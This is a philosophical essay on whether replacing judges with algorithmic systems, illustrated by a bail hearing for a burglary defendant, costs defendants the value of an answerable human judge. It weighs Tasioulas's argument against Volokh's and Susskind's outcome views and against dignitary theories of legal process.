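# The value of being judged by a fellow rational agent, and whether algorithmic decision-making threatens it

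## What is at issue when a machine judges a person?

In algorithmic decision-making, a computer system, rather than a human, decides a person's case. Most arguments about it concern whether the systems make fewer mistakes than people do, whether they treat some groups worse than others, and how much time and money they save. Moral and legal philosophers have also asked whether, even if the systems decided very well, a person would lose something of value by not being judged by a fellow human being who can weigh reasons and answer for the result.

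In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas discusses a remark by Mandeep Dhami, a psychology professor at Middlesex University who has worked with criminal offenders. He takes it from Hannah Fry's *Hello World* (2018), a popular book about algorithms. Dhami says the offenders prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even though they know the human might make more errors. "They want that human touch," she says. Dhami herself would rather have algorithmic sentencing than a fallible human being.

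The remark is weak evidence, since it sums up one psychologist's experience and Tasioulas cites no survey to support it. The preference is not universal either. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article, claims that consumers prefer an algorithm in a range of representative scenarios. Still, the preference needs some explanation, because a judge who makes more errors is, on the face of it, a worse judge. Someone who wants that judge anyway may be confused, or may expect the errors to favour him. Or he may want something besides a correct decision, and then one can ask whether it is worth having.

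### A defendant before trial

Suppose the police have arrested a man for burglary. His trial is months away, and a court must decide today whether he waits for it at home or in jail. No court has convicted him of the burglary. If he goes home, he may fail to appear or commit another offence. If he goes to jail, he may lose his job, and nobody will be able to fetch his daughter from school. In one version of the case, a judge hears him and decides. In the other, a computer system calculates a risk from his criminal record and the present charge, then issues the order to detain or release him.

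Researchers have compared judges with algorithms on almost exactly this task. Fry, in *Can an algorithm deliver justice?*, an extract from her book, describes a study of New York City, where three-quarters of a million people had a bail hearing between 2008 and 2013. The researchers built an algorithm that estimated, from the records, how likely each defendant was to break the terms of bail. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in its riskiest group. Of that group, just over 56 per cent failed to appear in court and 62.7 per cent committed new crimes while on bail. The researchers estimated that the algorithm could send 41.8 per cent fewer defendants to jail with no rise in crime. Alternatively, it could leave the number of releases as it was and cut the rate of skipping bail by 24.7 per cent. (Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019)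 gives this last figure as a reduction in crime of up to 24.7 per cent, which is not the same thing: a missed court date is not a robbery.)

These figures are estimates because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers had to infer it. Better data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Other comparisons have also favored the human. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports a study of a single judge's bail decisions in which an algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge more accurate, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. The machine's greater accuracy is therefore an assumption of the case, not an established fact about courts. It is the right assumption to make, since the offenders' preference is puzzling only if the human is less accurate.

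Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, complains that enthusiasts for algorithms treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and so overlook the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on his dependants. A system that predicts better than the judge could therefore still make worse decisions. He adds that where several values compete, there may be no single best decision, only a range of acceptable ones. We therefore make the generous assumption that an "accurate" system takes the daughter and the gravity of the charge into account, and that its decisions about whom to detain fall within the range that the law and good sense allow more often than the judge's do.

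The system in the case replaces the judge, but in most actual uses of algorithms in courts, a human decides with a system's advice. This is known as decision support. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, treat the choice between bail and jail as the standard illustration, since judges in several American jurisdictions can see a predicted risk of reoffending before they choose. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no judicial system in which AI has replaced human judges, and cites a May 2025 declaration, presented by a European association of judges, that it never should.

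An algorithm's advice can strongly influence a judge's decision without replacing the judge. Fry describes the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and came before a Wisconsin judge in 2013 with a plea deal. The judge looked at Zilly's score from COMPAS, a commercial program for assessing the risk of reoffending, rejected the deal, and raised the sentence from one year in county jail to two years in state prison. Although the score may well have caused the increase, a judge passed the sentence, and Zilly could have asked him to explain it.

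The distinction between advising a judge and replacing one matters because, with advice, we may not have to choose between accuracy and a human judge. Salomon, in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports research on pretrial hearings which concludes that a skilled judge working with an algorithm can outperform the algorithm alone, because the judge knows things that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether the defendant abuses drugs. Tasioulas considers replacement because it brings out the values at stake more forcefully, and the burglary case involves replacement for the same reason.

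### Three senses of dignity

People who object to the machine in such a case often say that it offends the defendant's dignity. "Dignity" has at least three senses, and the objection means something different in each.

The oldest sense of dignity is social rank. Jeremy Waldron (2009), a legal philosopher, recalls that a king, a bishop and a professor once each had a different dignity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the now familiar sense, an unearned worth that all persons have, became a settled meaning of the English word no earlier than about 1830 to 1850. In the courtroom, dignity as rank now belongs chiefly to the judge. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, describe a dignity of office that depends on social conventions and on the judge's conduct, and that can rise or fall. If a city hands its bail hearings to a computer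 system, its judges may lose dignity in this sense, but the defendants need not.

Immanuel Kant contrasts dignity, or intrinsic worth, with price in a passage that Hanna and Kazim (2021) quote at the start of *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*. Unlike a thing with a price, a thing with dignity has no equivalent that could replace it. Kant ascribes dignity to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. The defendant has this worth whether or not he broke into the house, and has as much of it in jail as at home, so no machine can take it from him. Tamez and Symons infer that worries about AI and dignity are mostly about social standing, though they grant that people can fail to recognise one another's intrinsic dignity even if nobody can diminish it.

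In the remaining sense, dignity is a claim to respect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, defines dignity as an especially weighty form of the respect that others owe someone because he is a person. In this sense, the defendant can have a grievance even when his worth is intact and his rank is not in question. Suppose the judge signs the order without looking up while the defendant is still explaining about his daughter. He may say that the judge treated him with contempt, even if the order sends him home.

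The three senses of dignity are compatible. Waldron thinks that the modern idea keeps something of the old one, and that human dignity is a high rank which every person now holds equally. But an argument that switches between the senses can go wrong. A judge who feels diminished by the arrival of an algorithm feels a loss of rank, which doesn't determine what anyone owes the defendant. Tasioulas uses "dignity" to mean worth, and his complaint is about respect for that worth.

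On his account, a vital part of that worth is rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against a course of action, and decide on the basis of those reasons. On the night before his court date, the defendant might feel a strong urge to take a bus to his brother's in another state. He exercises this capacity if he notices the urge, considers what he owes to the court and to his daughter, concludes that he ought to appear, and stays. Rational autonomy involves weighing ends as well as means. If he only worked out which bus would get him away fastest, he would be reasoning, perhaps very well, but not about whether to go. The judge exercises the same capacity when she asks what the law requires in his case and commits to an answer.

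### Kinds of value

Now suppose the judge lets the defendant speak, and he points out that one of the convictions on his record belongs to another man with the same name. She corrects the record and releases him. The hearing had instrumental value because it led to a better decision. It also had intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its useful effects, if it would have been good for someone to hear him even if nothing he said could have kept him out of jail.

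We can also distinguish output value from procedural value. Output value lies in what the court decides and in what follows from the decision, such as a man keeping his job or a burglary being prevented. Procedural value lies in how the court reaches the decision. It need not be intrinsic, because a procedure may be worth having only for its results. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas quotes, takes this view of a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility. He says they are valuable as "means to an end", the end being results that are fair, sound and efficiently produced. Tasioulas holds that it has intrinsic value for a person to have his case decided by someone who is answerable for the decision. Both think answerability is a valuable feature of procedure, but they disagree about whether it would still have any value if the results could be had without it.

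### The equal-output comparison

A thought experiment isolates that disagreement. One courthouse has a judge and another has an algorithmic system. The judge and the system reach the same decision about every defendant, at the same speed and cost, so any mistakes or prejudices in their decisions are also the same. Afterwards, the same people miss their court dates and the same people reoffend. If there is still a reason to prefer one courthouse, it must lie in the procedure. Tasioulas reasons similarly. He supposes that an AI tool's decisions agree with the law and that the legal justification really did bring them about, then asks what a human judge would still have that the tool lacks.

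Without a comparison like this, it is very hard to tell why someone prefers human judges. Someone who wants a human judge may believe that algorithms are biased, or that they jail too many people who would have done no harm. These reasons concern the algorithm's outputs, and a better algorithm would answer them. The comparison also removes the advantages that people claim for machines. Tasioulas reports, from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, that one judge in the American asylum system admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent, although cases were assigned to them at random. Such unwanted variability, which the book calls noise, is a serious charge against human judges, but it cannot count against them in the comparison because both courthouses have the same amount of it.

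Dhami's offenders show why the two courthouses need to release the same people. The offenders prefer the judge, who makes more errors, but that preference could still be about the outcome, because a court can make two kinds of error about bail. It can jail a man who would have caused no trouble, or release one who will. The New York judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated most dangerous. A defendant who suspects that he belongs in that group has a strong selfish reason to want a judge, unrelated to respect. If both courthouses release the same people, he no longer has that reason, and we can see whether he still prefers the judge.

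A defendant may feel taken seriously by a judge but merely processed by a system. These feelings are effects of the procedure, so a defender of output value can count them like any other effect. To test for intrinsic value, we have to hold the feelings equal too, for example by supposing that the defendant never learns who or what decided. Some readers will then see no important difference between the two procedures, while others will think that he has lost something without knowing it if the system decided.

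Because the comparison holds accuracy equal, it can show whether a procedural value exists but not how much accuracy anyone should give up for it.

### Three claims that people run together

The view that a machine should not judge a person usually rests on at least three claims, and each could be true while another was false. The first is that it is good in itself for a person to be judged by someone who can take responsibility for the decision and owes them reasons for it. The second is that machines cannot provide this value. The third is that this value outweighs the accuracy a court would gain by using the machine.

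Volokh values the judge's responsibility only as a means and denies that being judged by a fellow rational agent is valuable in itself, so for him the questions of whether a machine could provide that value and how much it should weigh do not arise. Someone else might accept the value but expect a future system to provide it, once systems can deliberate about ends and stand by their conclusions. That disagreement would be about what machines can do. A third person might accept that the value exists and that no machine can provide it, yet still want the system to decide about bail, because a man is better off at home with his daughter than jailed by mistake by a judge who can answer for the decision. Dhami's preference for the algorithm is compatible with this third position, so it is not by itself evidence against the value she seems to dismiss.

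Tasioulas asserts that the value exists and that machines cannot supply it, at least for AI "as we currently know it" and for the more general systems that some computer scientists anticipate. He leaves open how far gains in output could outweigh the value, and expects the answer to vary with the kind of decision and the setting. Anyone who concludes that a system must not decide simply because it cannot answer for what it does therefore goes further than Tasioulas. Those who argue, on the other side, that a defendant has nothing to complain of because the system makes fewer mistakes assume without argument that a correct decision is all the defendant could reasonably want from the court.

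## What is the argument that being judged by an answerable human is valuable in itself?

Tasioulas begins by asking whether replacing appellate judges with computer systems would serve the rule of law. He takes these judges' work to be reaching a decision in accordance with the law on a given set of facts. His conception of the rule of law is thin, covering requirements of form and procedure but not democracy, human rights or mercy. Advocates of the computer systems expect them to be best at following rules consistently, so if the systems fail to meet even this thin ideal, they will also fail to meet a richer one.

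He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have reasons to care how a decision comes about, as well as what it is.
2. The requirements of the rule of law, including the requirement that officials apply the law they have announced, mainly serve respect for the rational autonomy of the people subject to that law.
3. Whoever decides a person's case fully respects his rational autonomy only if she can explain the decision by the reasons that led to it, can answer for it, and exercises in judging the same rational capacity that she recognises in him.
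4. Nobody can answer for a decision without being able to commit to it after weighing the reasons for and against.
5. AI systems of the present kind cannot make commitments.
6. So a person whose case such a system decides has no answerable judge, and lacks part of the respect that the rule of law exists to secure.
7. Having an answerable judge is valuable apart from the results.
8. So this person loses something valuable in itself, even if a good judge would have made the same decision.

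Without the seventh premise, the argument would show only that the system withholds a kind of respect. Someone could accept that and still say we want this respect from judges because it keeps them careful.

### Reasons about how to decide

Tasioulas defends the first premise with the example of choosing a life partner. A woman has reason to choose well, but she also has reason to make the choice herself instead of leaving it to a kindly parent or a government data analyst, even if she reasonably believes that they would judge better. So there are reasons to decide in a particular way, apart from the reasons to decide well. The example is less help with courts, because what matters in it is that the person whose life is at stake makes the choice. In both courthouses, someone or something other than the burglary defendant decides whether to release him, and the example gives him no reason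 to care which. One could consistently think that people should choose their own spouses and that only the results matter in bail hearings.

The second premise connects the argument more directly to courts. Tasioulas takes eight requirements for the rule of law from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller: laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should follow them. Suppose the law requires courts to hold missed hearings against a defendant. A defendant who knows this can consider it when he decides whether to turn up. If judges then ignore the law and decide by mood, they make his deliberation pointless. Fuller called such departures "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Tasioulas grants that the rule of law also serves predictability and liberty, but he thinks these are secondary.

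If predictability were the main point of the rule of law, a machine whose decisions reliably matched the law would give people everything the rule of law has to offer. Tasioulas replies in a footnote that predictability is better when people foresee a decision by understanding the reasons the official will act on than when they merely notice a pattern in what officials do. But one has to care about reasons already to think that kind better.

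### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* to show what respect for rational autonomy involves. In it, an Athenian compares two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor, who mostly treats other slaves, hurries from patient to patient, neither giving nor listening to any account of the illness, and prescribes by trial and error with the confidence of a tyrant. The doctor who treats free citizens investigates the origin of the disease, discusses it with the patient and his friends, learns from them and teaches them, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Plato wanted lawmakers to imitate the second doctor by adding preambles that explained the purpose of their laws.

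Tasioulas applies the comparison to judges. The slave doctor copies prescriptions that have worked before, much as a machine learning system extracts patterns from past cases, and his patient just receives the treatment. The free doctor makes the patient a partner in the cure. A judge is like the free doctor when she listens to the parties' arguments and shows in her reasons that she has considered them.

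The passage is weak evidence for a value apart from results. The free doctor probably cures more people, because he learns things from his patients that the slave doctor never hears, and his patients are more willing to take their medicine. The Athenian also complains that the slave doctor's method makes patients more hostile. Someone who cared only about cures would therefore choose the free doctor too. The slave doctor also differs from a machine, since he is human and could explain himself if he took the trouble. Tasioulas notes that the slave doctor fails to use his rational autonomy, whereas a machine has none. Elsewhere Tasioulas says that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer, and that it may hardly matter whether a person or a machine makes the diagnosis. His two remarks about medicine are consistent if what matters is how doctor and patient decide on a treatment, rather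 than how anyone finds the tumour.

### Explaining and answering

The third premise requires an explanation, and Tasioulas thinks a machine learning system may not provide one. Even its makers may not understand why it reached a decision, the company may keep the explanation secret, or the explanation may be too technical for the defendant to follow. It may also be the wrong kind of explanation. His examples are an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, and Lex Machina, a program that predicts the outcome of American patent suits from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used those predictions as decisions, there would be no legal reason why the losing side lost. Lastly, a system might produce an excellent legal justification that had played no part in the decision, which Tasioulas calls "fool's gold". Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John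 Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues similarly that even a perfect forecast of what a good judge would decide comes from correlations in legal texts, and so does not rest on the sort of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs.

These complaints concern one type of technology, and an older kind of program, which applies rules that its makers wrote out in ordinary language, could avoid most of them. Tasioulas accepts this but says that such a program would still not be answerable. A human judge makes commitments at three levels: to the law as something that gives her reasons, to deciding cases in accordance with it, and to this decision as the one it requires. At each level she can reconsider whether to continue, and she could resign, dissent, or find for the other side. Because she can make these commitments, she can take responsibility for her decision, and the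 litigants can hold her responsible for it. If some future system could make the same commitments, the fifth premise would be false of it, though the other premises could still be true.

Reciprocity depends on the same capacity. The law guides both the citizen's conduct and the judge's decision, and each can expect the other to follow it. Tasioulas sees the jury as a way to extend this relation to more people, since it lets those without legal training do some of the judging.

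### The litigant who loses

Tasioulas supports the claim that answerability is valuable apart from results mainly with the case of a litigant who has lost. He says we can imagine her thinking the decision badly wrong and still valuing the fact that the judge acted on his understanding of the law and took responsibility for it. He adds that people may want their day in court even when they expect to lose. On this argument, if answerability mattered only as a means to good decisions, it should seem worthless to her after a bad one.

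This separates the value of answerability from the value of winning, but not from the value of good results in general. A patient who suffers a rare side effect can still value her doctor's choice of drug because the drug helps most people. The losing litigant may likewise value a responsible judge because responsible judges get most cases right, or because she hopes a higher court will find the mistake in his reasons.

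We can fix the example by setting it in the two courthouses that reach identical decisions. Both mistakenly jail the burglary defendant, and neither allows an appeal. In the first, he can say that the judge heard about his daughter, jailed him anyway, and owes him a reply. In the second, he can complain about his luck or the people who bought the system, but nobody weighed his daughter against the gravity of the charge. Many people will feel that he is worse off in the second courthouse. Others may feel the reverse, since being jailed by a person who should have known better can be harder to bear than being jailed by a mechanism. Tasioulas could accept this, because we resent only those who can answer for what they do. The man's bitterness toward the judge is a sign that she stood in a relation to him that the system did not, but it isn't a sign that the relation was worth having.

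Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a further argument about punishment. When a court punishes a burglar, it treats him as responsible for what he did, a form of respect that we do not extend to small children or animals. Tasioulas asks whether the fullest expression of this respect also requires a sentencer who can take responsibility for the sentence. He is right to put this as a question, because respect for the offender's agency does not by itself require the sentencer to be an agent too. His remark that a sentence involves public censure gives the argument better support. To blame someone is to address him, and a printed statement that he did wrong is hardly censure if nobody is blaming him. This would explain why a convicted burglar needs a human judge, but not why a man awaiting trial does, since nobody should be blaming him yet.

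### Answering for a system and answering for a decision

Tasioulas accepts the objection that people are still responsible when a machine decides, since they choose the system, select its training data and decide what it is for. But he argues that their responsibility is of a different kind from a judge's. Designers and officials answer to everyone affected for adopting a system whose particular decisions they often cannot foresee, while a judge answers for one decision to the person whose case it is.

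Suppose the defendant complains to the county official who bought the system. She can tell him how the county tested it, how often it makes mistakes, and why the county prefers it to the judges it used to have. If the tests were careless, he has a grievance against her. But if she did her job well and his case is one of the expected mistakes, she can defend the policy without saying anything about him. A judge, by contrast, has to say why she jailed *him*, and if she has no good reason, she has wronged him in particular.

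The difference also shows up in a comparison with law firm promotion in Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Partners check an associate's drafts one at a time. Once they trust her judgment overall, they make her a partner and stop checking. Volokh sees no reason to treat a reliable machine differently. However, the associate begins to answer for her own work when the partners stop checking it, whereas nobody takes over responsibility for the system's orders when the county stops checking them.

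The official might announce that she accepts responsibility for every order the system issues, as a government minister may resign over someone else's blunder in his department. The defendant would then have someone to blame, and perhaps someone to sue. But the official still could not give him her reasons for the decision, because she did not make it.

### The outcome view

Volokh would ask why any of this should matter if the decisions are good. He proposes testing an AI judge in a contest he names after John Henry, the legendary railroad worker who raced a steam drill. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads opinions by a program and by, say, ten human judges, without knowing which are which. Volokh considers the program good enough if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human judge does. He measures persuasion rather than correctness because lawyers disagree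 about which decisions are correct, but a panel persuaded by an opinion must think it correct. He also expects AI judges to justify more of their decisions in writing than human judges do, since nobody can trust them on the strength of their character.

Volokh does not require the reasons in the opinion to be the ones that produced the decision. He imagines one machine, Judge Hal, that contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them, and another, Judge Robby, that generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. Volokh would prefer Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often, even though it does not follow rules in the ordinary sense. In Tasioulas's terms, Robby's decisions conform to the law without complying with it, just as a man who never learned to drive conforms to the speed limit.

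Tasioulas is too quick to attribute to Volokh the hard-core consequentialist view that procedures have no value of their own, and to dismiss that view as obviously incorrect. Volokh does call his position a form of utilitarianism, but he means it as a view about how to choose judges. A panel of Kantians, he says, could use his test to find the judges whose results they think morally right. He has also considered whether we should be indifferent between a human judge and a black box whose decisions always matched hers, a question Robert Brussack raised in a review of a book by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Volokh says we should, because the human judge's mind is just as inscrutable as the box.

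That is a good answer to someone who prefers a human judge because he thinks he can see how her mind works. Tasioulas's point is different, because we can hold a judge to her decision without knowing how her brain produced it, just as we hold people to their promises. Volokh also asks how anyone could call a machine a bad judge after it has convinced him, in case after case, that it decided correctly. Tasioulas doesn't have to call it a bad judge. It may be very good at deciding cases, and the people it judges may still be missing something valuable.

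Near the end of his article, Volokh allows that some decisions may depend so much on our most important values that we will want humans to make them, however good the machine's decisions seem. His examples include the Supreme Court's cases on abortion and gun rights, which he would let a human council review. This exception is hard to justify if only results matter. But he offers it as a concession to what people may want, and his examples concern who should settle a country's fundamental law, not a defendant's interest in having an answerable judge.

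The British legal writer Richard Susskind takes a similar view in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), which Tasioulas quotes. Susskind recommends "outcome-thinking", which means focusing on the benefits judges bring rather than on how they work. He also calls it an "AI fallacy" to assume that a machine can do a person's job only by copying how the person does it. Susskind is right to reject that assumption, but Tasioulas does not make it. Tasioulas can accept that a machine reaches good decisions by its own methods and still hold that a good decision is only part of what a judge provides.

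Susskind is also concerned about the many people who cannot get their cases decided at all, and Tasioulas sympathises. He cites research finding that only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and a backlog of 30 million cases in India. A man who waits five years for a hearing has no answerable judge during those years. His case bears on how much accuracy and speed we should give up for answerability, but that trade-off arises only if answerability has some value.

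### Error correction, contestation and trust

Error correction is surely a large part of why courts have judges give reasons and put their names to them. A judge who must do this takes more care, and her reasons help a higher court see where she went wrong. Someone may therefore suspect that answerable judges are good only because they reduce errors. But in the two courthouses the final decisions are the same, even after appeals, so a difference in errors cannot be why someone prefers the judge.

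Tasioulas says that a reasoned decision assures the litigant that it agrees with the law *because* of the law, rather than by coincidence. A person might care about this assurance only because coincidences do not last, even though it looks like a procedural value. The judge and the system could agree on every case this year and disagree about the first unusual case next year. To exclude this worry, we have to suppose that they would agree about every case that could come before them, as Brussack's "always" implies. If someone still prefers the judge under that supposition, the reason is not a worry about errors.

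Being able to contest a decision and having someone answer for it can exist separately, so the value of the first may not fully explain the value of the second. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting litigants contest what an AI system contributes to a case. They may find mistakes, and contesting respects them as people who can reason about their own affairs, whether or not it changes the result. The second reason is close to Tasioulas's concern. But a city could let the defendant see and correct his record, submit arguments about his daughter and demand a fresh decision from a second system, all without anyone answering for the decision. Conversely, nobody can appeal against the judgment of a final court, yet its judges sign it and take responsibility for it. One might object that real contestation requires an opponent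 who can appreciate the force of an argument, but then contestation already includes much of what Tasioulas means by answerability and can't be used to explain it away.

Public trust is the remaining candidate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports how an American appeals court responded when a district judge told a newspaper that he had used AI in his work on an election case. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and warned about what the public might perceive. Whether AI replaces legal judgment is a separate worry from how its use looks to the public, and a court could deal with the second by not disclosing that use. If trust were all that mattered, a city could replace its judges with an actor who posed as a judge and read out the system's orders.

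Most of us would object to the actor, but perhaps only because the city was deceiving people. To remove the deceit, suppose a clerk accidentally sends the defendant's file to the system, the order comes back on the court's usual form, and nobody ever notices. The judge would have made the same order, and people trust the court as much as before. If the defendant has lost anything, he has lost having a person decide his case.

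Tasioulas must call this a loss. The sense of loss is much weaker here than in the case of the man who wanted a reply from the judge, and an outcome theorist can fairly suggest that the stronger feeling came from the man's anger rather than from anything he lacked. The comparison still shows that answerability differs from accuracy, contestability and trust. Whether it is also valuable depends on how we judge cases like these, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would attribute such judgments to psychology.

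### Dignitary theories of legal process

Lawyers were arguing about the value of procedure long before automating judges was a realistic proposal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. It looked at the interest at stake, the risk of error and how far further safeguards would reduce it, and what those safeguards would cost. On this approach, a hearing is worth having mainly because it prevents mistakes. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that the legal scholar Richard Posner had given a purely economic version in 1973, in which procedures should minimise the combined costs of errors and of running the courts.

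One can care about results without calculating like this. Dworkin held that a person is entitled to win if the law is on his side, even if society as a whole is worse off, and that a wrong decision does him a moral harm beyond any suffering it causes. But for Dworkin the harm lies in the decision being wrong, so if both courthouses jail the same innocent man, they do him the same harm.

"Dignitary" theorists hold that there is another way to wrong him. Robert Summers argued in a 1974 article that legal procedures have "process values" that do not depend on their results, so a court can mistreat someone even if it reaches the right decision. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, defended a dignitary theory of due process in the 1980s. He admitted that our feeling that process matters could be a delusion, since people who want a better result often complain about the procedure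 instead. But he thought it had some basis, because we do distinguish losing from being treated unfairly. Tasioulas's disappointed litigant makes the same distinction. In a 2011 essay, Waldron added that applying a law to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view and the court must attend to it.

Tasioulas belongs with these writers, who mostly discuss what the court must let the person do, such as learn the case against him, speak, and receive reasons. He goes beyond them by asking whether these rights would be worth as much if no human was listening. They had no occasion to ask this because they took it for granted that a human would decide. A machine could formally satisfy many of these rights. Waldron's remark comes closest to Tasioulas's premise, since it is doubtful that a system attends to a man's point of view merely by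 accepting his statement as input.

Dignitary theorists can also disagree about explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that, on a dignitarian view, the litigant mainly needs reasons he can dispute, so a plausible approximation of how the system works may be enough. After all, human judges do not disclose their real motives either. Their argument concerns systems that assist a judge, who still gives her own justification. Tasioulas is stricter. He holds that a judge can stand behind her reasons only if she acted on them, though how often real judges do so is open to doubt.

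Critics of dignitary theories complain of "procedural fetishism", a devotion to procedure that can make bad decisions look legitimate. Tasioulas partly concedes this, saying that reciprocity can lose some or even all of its value if officials systematically depart from the law or if the law is grossly unjust. The same is presumably true of answerability.

### Is "intrinsic" the right word?

The concession raises the question of why answerability's value should depend on whether the law is just, if answerability is valuable in itself. The answer depends on what "intrinsic value" means, and philosophers have used the term in two ways. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its internal nature. Others mean only that the thing is worth having for its own sake, apart from its effects.

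Christine Korsgaard, in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), argued that intrinsic value and final value are separate ideas. A thing's value is intrinsic if its source is the thing itself, and extrinsic if the source is something else. Its value is final if we value it as an end, and instrumental if we value it as a means. On the Kantian view she discusses, happiness is a final good but not an intrinsic one, because we want it for its own sake, yet it is good only if the happy person has a good will.

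Shelly Kagan's "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be valuable for its own sake because of its history, although it writes no better than other pens. Kagan is willing to call this value intrinsic. In Korsgaard's terms, it is final but extrinsic.

Answerability resembles the pen. The orders from the two courthouses are the same word for word. They differ only in that someone answers to the defendant for one of them, which is a fact about how two people are related. So by Moore's standard neither order can have an intrinsic value that the other lacks. It is simpler to say that answerability has final value than to satisfy the standard by assigning the value to a larger whole. That whole would have to contain the judge, the defendant and the decision, and also the law, since the value depends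 on the law being just. Final value is all Tasioulas needs, provided that by "intrinsic" he means valuable apart from useful effects.

The distinction matters to the dispute with Volokh. Two identical decisions are guaranteed to be equally good only if their value depends entirely on their internal features. Someone who thinks that Lincoln's pen is worth more than its twin has already rejected the principle that value depends only on such features. A skeptic may reply that the pen is valuable only for the feelings it stirs in people who see it, and he will probably say the same about the judge.

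Standing behind her decision is part of how a judge respects the defendant, just as thanking someone is a way of being grateful to him. Neither act is a means of producing a separate respect or gratitude. This helps with a possible objection to the numbered argument: if answerability is good because it respects the defendant's rational autonomy, it may seem to be a means to respect, and so not valuable for its own sake.

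Lastly, a final value can be conditional. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal commissioners sent people back into slavery. A commissioner who sincerely believed that the law required such an order could answer for it to the man he was sending back, but it is hard to see anything good in that. On Moore's view, this would be a reason to deny that answerability is ever good in itself. If its value is final but conditional, Tasioulas can say that answerability is good under tolerably just laws but loses its value when the laws are monstrous. He does not say how unjust a law has to be for that to happen.

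## What could a human judge give that a machine could not?

If having an answerable judge is good in itself, at least under tolerably just laws, which feature of the judge makes it good? The judge who hears the burglary defendant's case weighs legal reasons and commits to a decision. She also has feelings, lives under the same law as he does, and holds an office that makes his case her business. Tasioulas attributes the value mainly to her reasoning and commitment. Other writers attribute it to her other features, so they disagree with him and with one another about who could replace her.

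### Bearing the weight of a decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka argues that people who face a life sentence, or who learn that nobody will pay for the treatment that could save them, deserve a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for their particular lives. Someone must "bear the moral weight" of the decision, even if it is correct. To do this, a human agent has to endorse the judgment for this person, knowing what it will do to him, and tell him. It is not enough to be available for blame when things go wrong, or to read out a system's order, as a clerk might, however kindly.

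Her argument builds on a distinction from Stephen Darwall's article "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). We have appraisal respect for someone when we think well of her character or achievements. We show her recognition respect when we give proper weight, in deciding what to do, to some fact about her, above all the fact that she is a person. A judge who thinks the defendant a thoroughly bad man, and so has no appraisal respect for him, still owes him recognition respect, so she may not jail him merely to finish the hearing sooner.

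Susienka adds that only a moral agent can give recognition respect, and that in some relationships a particular person owes it, as a doctor does to her patients and a judge does to the defendants in her court. She argues that AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack self-consciousness and emotion and do not share our vulnerability. So if a system decides a case, the defendant does not get the recognition respect that the judge owed him, even if every expert agrees with the result. Sending all defendants to the same system would not help, because they would be equal only in that nobody had recognised any of them.

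Darwall's distinction does not fully support her in this conclusion. He defines recognition respect as a way of deliberating, and people deliberate about policies as well as cases. The council that buys the bail system may give great weight to the fact that defendants are persons. It may insist that the system take a child's needs into account and detain nobody whose risk is low. The council has then shown recognition respect to defendants in general, though nobody has shown it to this defendant.

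Susienka wants the second because the judge already stands in a relationship to the defendant. But a city that replaces its bail judges with an algorithm abolishes that relationship, so there is no judge left to neglect a duty to him. To show that the city has wronged him, Susienka would have to show that it owed him a judge in the first place, and she cannot derive that from the duties judges have once they are appointed. She does say that citizens have a responsibility for one another which they should not outsource, but this is very close to what she set out to prove, and it is the weakest point in her account.

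It is also unclear what bearing the weight involves. Susienka says that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". If the value lies in the judge's emotion, then an anguished beginner gives the defendant more than an experienced judge who decides with equal care but little distress. This is hard to believe, because the judge's distress is of little use to the defendant. The account is more plausible if the value lies in taking the decision seriously and endorsing it as one's own. But then it is close to Tasioulas's account, and feelings matter mostly because they help people take decisions seriously.

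Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions degrades the people who do it. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy requires every mature person to take part in forming the values people live by, and that it begins to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility". A judge who has to sign one detention order after another may start to wonder whether the bail law is good, but nothing prompts her to do so if a system issues the orders. People who stop making hard decisions may also lose the ability to make them.

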